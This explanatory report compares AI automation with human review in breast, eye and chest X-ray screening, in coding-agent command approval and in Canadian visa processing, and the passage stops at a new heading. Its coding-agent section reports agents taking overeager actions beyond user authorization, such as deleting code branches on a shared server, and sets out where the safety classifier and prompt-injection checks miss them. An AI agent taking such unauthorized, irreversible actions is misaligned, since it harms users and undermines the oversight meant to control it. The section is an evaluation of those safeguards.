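A radiologist read every scan in MASAI. The trial is therefore evidence for dropping many second readings, but it can't show that a clinic could safely drop the first. Jessie Gommers, the first author, points out in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the method still needs at least one radiologist. The trial also tested only one AI system in one country.

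MASAI was a success for AI that advises people, whereas advice brought no average gain in the experiment with 227 radiologists. The MASAI software was newer, marked where to look, and directed second readings to the riskiest scans, but the trial can't separate the effects of these differences. The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't show how much the single radiologist added on low-scoring scans.

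### PRAIM: scans with a "normal" label

The German study by Eisemann and colleagues, known as PRAIM, covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists could use viewing software from the company Vara. It labelled the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. A radiologist first read such a scan without help. If she found nothing, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious area, and she had to accept or reject the alert. The software gave no assessment of the remaining scans.

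The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women when AI was used and 5.7 when it was not, while the recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. About 60% of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), so overdiagnosis may account for part of the gain.

The safety net's 2,233 alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected about half of the alerts, and how many of those women had cancer won't be known until follow-up is complete.

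The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the scans labelled "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult scans. Easy scans were therefore more common in the AI group. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and reweight the data to compare scans with the same AI label and the same radiologists.

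The raw detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so the reweighting more than doubled the gain. It also turned a higher raw recall rate with AI (44.5 against 38.4) into a slightly lower one, presumably because radiologists who recall many women also used the AI more. Eisemann and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and found no sign of remaining bias when they replaced the AI with a placebo. Even so, their result depends much more on statistical choices than MASAI's does.

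PRAIM provides evidence, which MASAI couldn't, on what radiologists contribute when they read scans that an AI would clear. Across both groups, the AI labelled 262,055 scans "normal". Radiologists recalled 3,067 of the women with these scans for tests and found 45 cancers, or one for every 68 women recalled. Among women with other scans, they found one for about every six recalled.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan labelled "normal" and 30 seconds on one without a label. A clinic that formally keeps a person on every case may gain little from that person if they spend only 16 seconds on four images. Among scans with the label, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 7,700 in the AI group and 1 in 4,300 in the control group. Complacency could explain the lower rate, but radiologists in the AI group recalled at least as large a share of these women. Chance could also explain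 it, since the rates rest on only 20 and 25 cancers, as could the radiologists' choice of viewer.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans labelled "normal". Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have done 56.7% less reading. Screening would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group. The calculation was retrospective and leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

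### Decision referral

Vara's software is based on *decision referral*, another name for automation with escalation. The AI can decide that a scan is normal or that it is suspicious, and it refers the rest to a radiologist. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues simulated this on past German scans in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). The table gives results from two sites whose scans the developers hadn't used to train the AI.

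| | Share of cancers caught | Share of healthy women cleared | Share of scans correctly cleared by AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, more automatic clearing | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, less automatic clearing and more alerts | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

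The AI was less accurate than the average radiologist, but dividing the scans between them gave a better result than either alone. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, then at the main setting the combination catches about 1.6 more cancers and raises about 100 fewer false alarms per 10,000 women than a single radiologist. The last two rows show the effect of changing the thresholds. With more automatic clearing, there are fewer false alarms, but the combination catches slightly fewer cancers than a radiologist would.

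These results overstate the accuracy of both the radiologists and the AI because the data included only cancers that screening had found. A cancer that both radiologists missed was not in the data, so clearing it did not count against the AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which evaluated a Google system on British scans, followed women for 39 months and included cancers found later. With those cancers counted, the first radiologist caught 43.7% of cancers and the AI caught 54.1%.

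Leibig and colleagues compared decision referral with a single radiologist, although two radiologists read each screening exam in Germany. They also treated the AI's confident judgments as final, which made the simulation a fair model of automation but left out how radiologists would respond to a queue of harder cases. Vara funded the study, and Vara employees co-wrote both it and PRAIM.

### AITIC: scans that count as normal unread

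AITIC, a Spanish trial that *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026, went further than MASAI or PRAIM. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarizes it. The trial included 31,301 women in Córdoba. About 17,300 had ordinary mammograms, and the others had *tomosynthesis*, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a layered image.

The design was *paired*, so every woman's scan went through both strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara (the same version as in MASAI) scored it from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the others with the AI's help.

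| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Detection rate per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy reduced reading by 63.6% and found more cancers, but it raised the recall rate by 14.8% in relative terms. The recall rate therefore missed the researchers' non-inferiority margin of 5%, as OncoDaily reports, although Allegretto's news report, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, states that it met the standard.

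About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as ordinary ones. Local rules may also have contributed to the increase in recalls. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, Córdoba's programme holds no consensus conference and recalls a woman if either radiologist wants to. A conference like Germany's might have prevented some of the additional recalls.

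The two strategies together found 252 cancers, of which 54 were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by the standard strategy. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 had low scores, so nobody read those scans under that strategy. Radiologists working with the AI read the other 13 but did not recall the women. Leaving a scan unread can only lose cancers, so the gain in detection must have come entirely from the scans that people read with AI support. A programme that used the same support and also read the low-scoring scans might have found up to 11 more cancers.

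PRAIM and AITIC allow an estimate of what a programme loses when people stop reading its low-risk scans. The AITIC figures for the two kinds of scan are approximate because they come from the published percentages.

| | Scans the AI rated low-risk | Cancers radiologists found among them | Rate | Readings per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, mammography | 262,055 | 45 | 1 in 5,800 | 11,600 |
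| AITIC, mammography | 10,800 | 2 | 1 in 5,400 | 10,800 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | 9,100 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |

Two cancers are too few to give a precise rate, but the two mammography figures agree well. At $10 a reading, the price used in the chest X-ray experiment, reading the low-risk scans costs about $116,000 per cancer found in PRAIM, not counting unnecessary recalls, and about $20,000 for tomosynthesis in AITIC. The case for leaving scans unread is therefore much stronger for ordinary mammograms than for tomosynthesis, at least with this software and this threshold.

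The threshold for clearing scans can be set at different scores. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists a simulation in which the same version of Transpara cleared only scans that scored 3 or less. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a 2019 feasibility study, clearing scans that scored up to 5 would have reduced reading by 47% and left 7% of the cancers unread. AITIC cleared scans that scored up to 7 and left 4% of the known cancers unread. The comparison with the 2019 study is rough, partly because a quarter of that study's scans showed cancer, but it suggests that the technology has improved.

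*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the software used in MASAI and AITIC with a newer version on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. Better software may therefore clear fewer of the cancers that radiologists would have found, but do little about those that radiologists also miss.

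### What a paired trial can and can't show

A paired design is efficient because each woman serves as her own comparison. In a randomized trial, one group may by chance include more women with cancer. AITIC tested both strategies on the same women, so the difference in detection depends only on the cancers found by one strategy and not the other, 54 for one and 24 for the other. This is why 31,301 women were enough for a clear result on detection.

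The design also protected the women, because two radiologists read every scan under the standard strategy. The 11 women whose cancers had low AI scores were therefore still diagnosed. But because every scan was read, the trial provides only limited evidence about clinics that leave scans unread.

OncoDaily notes that the trial's design could not assess interval cancers. If the researchers followed all 31,301 women for two years, every interval cancer they counted would be one that both strategies had missed, so the count could not favour either strategy. Comparing the strategies would require knowing how many of the 24 cancers found only by the standard strategy would have become interval cancers without it, and how many of the 54 found only by the AI strategy would have done so without that strategy. Nobody can find this out, because doctors have already treated those women.

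A randomized trial could answer this, but it would have to be very large. Eleven cancers among 31,301 women is 0.35 per 1,000. If all eleven had become interval cancers, the interval cancer rate would have risen by 20%, assuming a usual rate of 1.76 per 1,000, as in MASAI's control group. MASAI, with more than three times as many women, could only just exclude an increase of that size. Better detection on the scans that people read would offset some of the increase, making the net effect even harder to measure.

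The paired design also provides little evidence about how radiologists would behave if nobody read the low-scoring scans, because in the trial someone else would read them. Radiologists might recall more women if they knew those scans went unread, or fewer after a year of seeing only suspicious scans.

A clinic that adopted the AI strategy would have trouble checking it with an ordinary audit sample. If the true rate of missed cancers is about 1 in 5,500, a random audit of 2,000 unread scans would probably contain none. By the rule of three, the clinic would need about 15,000 scans with no missed cancers to show that the rate is below 1 in 5,000. Matching its list of unread scans against a cancer registry would work better. This finds the cancers that matter most to patients, but it takes two or three years, and the software will probably have changed by then. Vara updated its AI models three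 times during PRAIM.

Clinics also need to watch for faster changes in the AI's scores. When researchers ran the Google system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted from those in the earlier data, so the threshold needed recalibrating. A programme can detect such a shift within weeks by tracking the share of scans the AI clears, well before any interval cancer appears. A UK trial called EDITH will compare several AI tools across 30 sites, according to Imperial College London.

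### Diabetic eye screening

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. The system, originally called IDx-DR, screens for diabetic eye disease. Diabetes can damage the retina without early symptoms, so doctors recommend regular examinations. A staff member at an ordinary doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software returns one of two results. If the result is negative, the patient should return in 12 months, and no doctor looks at the photographs. If it is positive, the patient should see an eye specialist, who makes the diagnosis.

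In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 900 people at ten primary-care sites. It flagged 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of the others. Independent experts graded more detailed images of the same patients' eyes, so the researchers could directly measure how often the software missed disease. Mammography has no equivalent examination that researchers could reasonably give to every healthy woman.

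A miss rate of about 13% is less serious than it sounds for a system that works alone, because this disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should have another test in a year. A breast-screening AI that clears scans without a human reading them replaces two specialists, whereas an eye-screening AI in a primary-care office often reaches people who would otherwise have had no examination. The eye-screening AI can prevent blindness in those patients even if it misses more cases than a specialist would, but it would do harm if it replaced specialist examinations that people already attend.

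### Chest X-rays

Most chest X-rays taken for routine checks are normal, so they are another candidate for automatic clearing. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies and concluded that the technology is ready for clinical use. On average, the AIs flagged 97.8% of abnormal X-rays and could clear 42.3% of all X-rays.

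The review itself rates the certainty of its evidence as low, because five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias and the results varied widely. The share of X-rays that the AI could clear ranged from 15% to 99.8%, partly because hospital patients have more abnormalities than people at a routine check, and partly because of inconsistent counting. For example, the review gives 28% for a Danish study, but that is the share of *normal* X-rays cleared. As a share of all the X-rays in that study, it was under 9%.

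In the study with the 99.8% figure, which covered about a million X-rays in India, the AI's error rate was far lower than its miss rate. Only 0.1% of the X-rays that the AI cleared were abnormal, but those 1,011 X-rays made up a third of the 3,033 abnormal ones.

Only one of the large studies, in Moscow, took place under real working conditions. An AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 preventive X-rays, and costs fell by 43.7%. The review reports 290 missed abnormalities and no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays. An AI with a meaningful threshold is unlikely to produce no false alarms across that many X-rays, so the researchers may have counted them in an unusual way. Vasilev led both the review and this study, which provides the review's most favourable evidence.

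Vasilev and colleagues propose having two independent AIs check each X-ray and clearing it only if both call it normal. They estimate that this would still save 40.4% of the cost, and they expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors. The second AI would probably catch some errors, but it can't catch a mistake that both make, and models trained on similar images are likely to share some mistakes.

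### What regulators and programmes permit

Regulators allow a particular product to work without a doctor for a particular use. The FDA has authorized other autonomous systems for diabetic eye disease since 2018. In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the Moscow results largely to a legal framework the city created for testing AI in radiology, and they name regulation as a main reason similar studies are lacking elsewhere.

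A device's approval doesn't by itself allow a screening programme to leave scans unread. Vara's software is certified in Europe as a tool that helps radiologists, and a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each scan in the German programme. Using the "normal" label to clear scans would therefore require changing the programme's rules as well as an approved product. Eisemann and colleagues call for guidelines on when AI-supported reading could replace human double reading. According to Allegretto, the AITIC researchers also call for studies of the legal and safety questions. The MASAI method is easier to adopt because a radiologist remains responsible for each scan, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it.

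### Whether radiologists and AI should work separately

In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argue that AI and radiologists should divide the work, each with a defined role. They say that giving radiologists an AI's opinion has often produced disappointing results. Some radiologists ignore good advice and others follow bad advice, as in the experiment with wrong AI ratings of mammograms. Under their proposal, the AI and the radiologist could do their parts in sequence, or a clinic could send some cases to the AI, some to a radiologist and some to both.

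In breast screening, PRAIM's AI safety net intervened only after the radiologist had finished reading, and it found 204 cancers. Decision referral was useful even though its AI was worse than the radiologists overall. In AITIC, fewer than half of the cancers that the AI strategy missed were in the low-scoring scans that nobody read.

MASAI is the main evidence on the other side. Its radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks while they read, so the roles overlapped, and the results were better than those of two radiologists without AI. That is hard to reconcile with a general claim that assistance fails. Rajpurkar and Topol could reply that the AI in MASAI also sorted the cases, by choosing which scans a second radiologist would read, and that nobody compared this arrangement with one that fully separated the roles. A trial that randomly assigned scans to reading with visible marks, reading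 followed by an alert, or automatic clearing would settle much of this.

The choice is more pressing in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Topol says it is therefore unclear whether the saving in MASAI would carry over, because most of it came from dropping second readings. He suggests delegating very low-risk scans to AI instead, which in an American clinic would remove the only human reading. In PRAIM, pairs of radiologists found one cancer in every 5,800 low-risk scans. Delegating these scans in an American clinic would add fewer missed cancers than that rate implies, because one radiologist working alone might have missed some of them anyway. The clinic would also save only one reading per scan instead of two.

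## Company data on approval prompts in coding agents

Software companies face the same design choice, but the decisions come much faster than in a screening clinic. A *coding agent* is an AI that works towards a goal set by a programmer, such as fixing a bug, by running commands on the programmer's computer. Most commands are harmless, such as listing files or running tests, but a few could delete a database or send a password to an outside server. An agent may propose hundreds of commands a day, and a bad one can do damage within seconds.

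The usual safeguard is a co-pilot design, in which the agent proposes a command and the user approves or refuses it. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, described an alternative called *auto mode*. A second AI model, the classifier, decides whether the agent's commands can run, and the user sees a prompt only in special cases. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans.

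### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, commands that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, as do some others that the company considers low-risk. The rest go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence its decision.

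Whether a command counts as dangerous depends on what it would do and whether the user authorized it. More than twenty rules describe effects to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security, or skipping review on shared systems. A user can lift many of these blocks by asking for the specific action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent moved to delete copies of the code on a shared server. The rules block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine.

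The classifier runs a fast check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested both checks on 10,000 real commands from its employees and on 52 *overeager* actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Safe commands blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

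If 1 command in 1,000 is overeager, then in every 10,000 commands the second check prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through one more overeager action. The agent usually only has to retry after a needless block, but auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the user then has to approve commands by hand. With the fast check alone, which is stricter, a session of harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 commands.

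The 17% is about nine actions in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

When a command is blocked, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the job, whereas a doubtful refund request goes straight to a person. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a *sandbox*, a restricted area that limits what the agent can reach. An AI reviewer judged the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found another way in 4 of those cases and asked the user about the other 3. Under manual approval, it would have asked the user about all 720.

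### What users do with prompts

Anthropic's March account reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. Some surely do, but the rate is weak evidence for this, because careful users would also approve most prompts if most commands were safe. If 1 command in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. OpenAI's AI reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99% of its 720 cases. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent improved, or that different people were using it.

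The steps users take to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had very broad rules.

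Users seem to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong. If so, these users have replaced frequent approvals with monitoring, which Fitts and colleagues thought people did badly.

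In practice, then, the alternative to auto mode is often no review at all. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every command.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for what they knew was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The company also put the same commands to the classifier. The published totals imply this breakdown:

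| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the experiments on complacency. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so the drop may not be entirely due to fatigue.

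Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have helped very little. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, the testers missed 110, or 95%. That miss rate is above the 85% at which full review stopped being worthwhile in the earlier high-stakes example.

Real users would probably do better than the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. Approving a destructive command there had no consequences for them, and they had little sense of what was normal. They knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the study was measuring. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. Even so, real users would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the classifier on commands like these. The finding that the classifier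 did better is therefore much more believable than the size of its lead.

The experiment also measured only whether bad commands were caught, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate of needless blocks comes from the March test, which used an earlier version. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, the 89% depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose, although the result for the testers still reflects more than a thousand people.

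Anthropic's data from real use also show a lower rate of serious harm with auto mode, among sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The company had an AI model grade the harm in flagged sessions from May and June 2026 on a scale of 0 to 10. Serious harm (7 or higher) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may prefer manual approval for riskier work. The safety systems may also flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower its percentage even if the mode were no safer.

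The developer Simon Willison responded to the data the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and he wants more independent confirmation that Anthropic has dealt with it.

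The company had commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection against three of its models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But even with all permission checks off, attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Most of the protection therefore came from the models themselves, and the test provides almost no evidence about who should approve commands. The 720 attempts also consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. By the rule of three, no successes in 72 scenarios supports a success rate below about 4%, rather than the 0.4% that 720 independent attempts would support.

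### Ambiguous instructions

An independent test found a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine work on computer systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left something else unclear, such as which items it covered or how much it was safe to affect. The agent's attempts to carry out the requests included 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the ones that went beyond what the user had authorized.

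Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from what each test counted. Auto mode does not send every action to the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions fell outside its scope. Ji and colleagues counted the harmful ones among those 93 as misses, because a user would suffer the damage either way. The classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions among the 160 it reviewed.

The remaining difference probably comes mostly from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so a person had already recognized each one as wrong. Ji and colleagues chose cases where the limits of the user's permission were hard to see. They say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier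 might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

In the independent test, the classifier blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions it reviewed and 29.7% of the unacceptable ones, so it did no better than chance on these cases. An organization therefore can't fix the problem by making the classifier stricter, because that would block more acceptable actions along with the unacceptable ones. The test used the version available in early April, and Anthropic has since added rules and given the classifier more information about the code it protects. The results also depend on the researchers' view of what a vague request permits, and reasonable people could disagree with that view.

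Nobody tested users on the same cases, but users should have their greatest advantage over the classifier here because they know what they meant. If a user asks the agent to delete old branches, for example, the classifier can only infer which ones. A short question from the agent would settle many ambiguous cases. Yet according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request calls for them.

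### Choosing the design for each command

The possible harm in a coding session can change completely from one command to the next, whereas the loss at a refund desk is limited by the size of the refund. On Anthropic's harm scale of 0 to 10, a reversible action like overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A company can often tell a good deal about the stakes from the command before it runs, so it can choose a different design for each kind of command.

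Claude Code lets users and administrators write rules that allow some commands to run freely, block others, and force a prompt for a third group even in auto mode. The classifier handles most of the remaining commands, but it is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside. Similarly, the AI reviewer in OpenAI's Codex can approve low-risk actions on its own, but it can approve high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorization.

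An invented example shows when a prompt is worth its cost. Suppose 1 in 100 changes to a live system would do $50,000 of damage, and the classifier misses 11% of these, leaving an expected loss of $55 per change. A reviewer who catches 80% of the missed changes saves $44, which justifies a $5 review. If he catches only 5%, as the testers did, he saves less than $3 and the review isn't worth its cost. For a routine command with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $500 of damage, the remaining loss at the same miss rate is about half a cent, less than any human review would cost.

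The value of a prompt therefore depends partly on how many others the user sees. A company that asks for approval of everything may get reviewers like the testers. It has a better chance of getting careful answers if it asks only about changes to live systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Claude Code starts in manual mode by default in organizations that have applied Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

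A company can also limit the harm an agent can do, so that fewer commands need review. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Willison prefers this approach, and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. One advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of a particular command. But a sandboxed agent can't do work that requires outside systems, such as releasing a new version of a website.

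Users also pay much more attention to some questions than to others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Part of the difference is that users often reject a plan to request changes, since the on-screen option is to keep planning and they can then tell the agent what to alter. Plans are also more likely than single commands to contain something a user would want to change. Still, a thirteenfold difference is hard to explain if users simply approve whatever an agent proposes.

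Reviewing a plan has several advantages over reviewing each command. The plan comes before the work starts, it is about what the user wants, and one decision covers many commands. Claude Code lets a user approve a plan and then continue in auto mode, so a person judges the direction and the classifier checks each step. Plan review wouldn't catch a destructive command that the plan never mentioned, and a high rejection rate doesn't prove that users reject the right plans. A company could test whether they do by planting a harmful step in some plans, as Anthropic did with single commands.

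## Records and inquiries from public agencies and insurers

Public agencies and insurers rarely run experiments on their own decision systems. Most of the evidence comes from impact assessments, court filings, public inquiries and documents that employees pass to journalists. These records can show in detail how a design works and fails, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it fails, because they mostly cover systems that ended in scandal or that the agency itself described.

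### Canadian visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses one-sided automation for several kinds of application. A visitor to Canada must be *eligible*, for example by showing that she can pay for the trip and will leave afterward, and *admissible*, which mainly concerns crime and security. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, describes software that sorts visa applications and approves the eligibility of certain straightforward ones. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the officer can also overturn the software's finding. An officer fully reviews every other application, and the software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

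Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on access-to-information requests, explains how the department built its rules for applications from China. Officers in Beijing wrote some of the rules from experience and statistics. Software then searched past applications for combinations of characteristics that had consistently led to approval or refusal, and arranged them as a decision tree, a series of either-or questions. The confidence threshold applies to each rule, so the department approves every applicant who fits a rule that meets it. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) describes a typical simple case as a visitor whom Canada has approved in the past ten years. It also reports that the software makes eligibility assessments of simple files 87% faster.

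IRCC also audits the automatic approvals by sending an unspecified percentage of them to officers for full review. The audit measures whether officers agree with the software, not whether either is right. Bellissimo Law Group told Parliament it worried about software learning from biased past decisions. If officers used to be too strict with applicants from one country, the software will classify fewer of those applicants' cases as routine, and an audit of its approvals won't reveal the problem.

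Comparing the applications that the software passed on to officers might show whether its rules are too narrow for some countries. If officers approve nearly all of these applicants from one country but far fewer from another, the rules for the first country are probably too narrow. *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (Immigration News Canada, 2025) reports that Canada's immigration department plans to compare error rates between demographic groups for a newer model that handles study-permit extensions. The department trained that model only on data from 2024 onwards because the rules for students had changed.

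Outside checks have been more limited than the paperwork suggests. The department published its assessment of the visa software in January 2022, when it extended the system from China and India to the whole world. The accompanying peer review dates from 2018, and IRCC acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the review doesn't cover everything in the government's 2019 directive on automated decisions. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined both documents. The peer reviewers liked the decision tree because people can follow its reasoning, but recommended trying more complex models too. IRCC kept the tree so it could explain the results. Das and colleagues also found that only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk asked for a long written answer.

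The department's description of its design is accurate for visas but not for everything it processes. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programmes in which software can approve a whole application, including admissibility and the final decision, without an officer. These are the electronic authorization that many visa-exempt travellers need before flying to Canada and a temporary scheme for Ukrainians. Neither programme uses machine learning.

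When the software wrongly finds a visitor eligible, the harm falls mostly on the government, and the officer who checks admissibility may still catch the mistake. When it fails to recognize a routine case, the applicant waits longer. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which covers work permits, states that the stakes of the decisions are very high, yet rates the software's effect on people's rights, health and finances as "little to no impact" because the software can only approve.

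### What happens to the applications that software doesn't approve

That reasoning assumes that sorting does no harm to the people left in the queue. In the online discussions that Das and colleagues collected, applicants described waiting as a serious harm in itself. One had applied for her parents to visit during the summer and was refused. She later found out she was pregnant and applied again because she needed their help. An officer must have refused the first application, and her post can't show how the software had sorted it. But the post does show why the visa system's official rating, "moderate and reversible", may poorly describe what a delay or refusal does to a family.

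The sorting could also influence the officer. IRCC teaches its staff that the lack of an automatic approval isn't a recommendation to refuse, according to a written answer on openparliament.ca (2024). The department doesn't tell visa officers the software's rules or the results of its analysis. But for work permits, officers receive a spreadsheet that shows how the software sorted each application. To keep the sorting from swaying them, the department relies on training and a manual, which explains that the groups don't indicate risk.

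Hiding the software's result from officers has a limited effect, because an officer who has to assess eligibility from scratch can infer that the software didn't approve the application. As at the refund desk, bad cases make up a larger share of escalated files than of all files, so an officer can reasonably become a little stricter. But that officer will also refuse more applicants who did nothing wrong.

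IRCC states that officers still approve most of the non-routine applications to extend a visit, so escalation there isn't the same as refusal, but it could still raise the refusal rate. If officers now refuse the simple cases in the audit sample more often than they refused similar cases before the software arrived, the queue may be making them stricter. An agency would miss this effect if it treated every disagreement in the audit as a software error.

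Refusals can also change when the sorting changes. In 2024 the department increased its scrutiny of high-risk countries, using new indicators, new guidance for officers and changes to how it sorted applications by risk. IRCC (2025), in a briefing for an incoming minister, reported a global visa refusal rate 16% higher that year and attributed this to the stronger screening. The figures can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the guidance, but they leave open the possibility that the software affects refusals even if it never refuses an application itself.

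Human officers may also refuse applications hastily. They use a spreadsheet tool called Chinook, which displays many applications on one screen and can generate standard refusal notes. IRCC insists that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. Immigration lawyers fear that it encourages officers to refuse applications in bulk. Das and colleagues quote a post about a traveller with C$1,500 and a four-hour layover in Canada, whom an officer refused on the grounds that his finances were insufficient for the trip. A single post proves little about how carefully officers read files, but the traveller could not tell from the standard reason what he should have done differently.

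### Child-protection calls in Allegheny County

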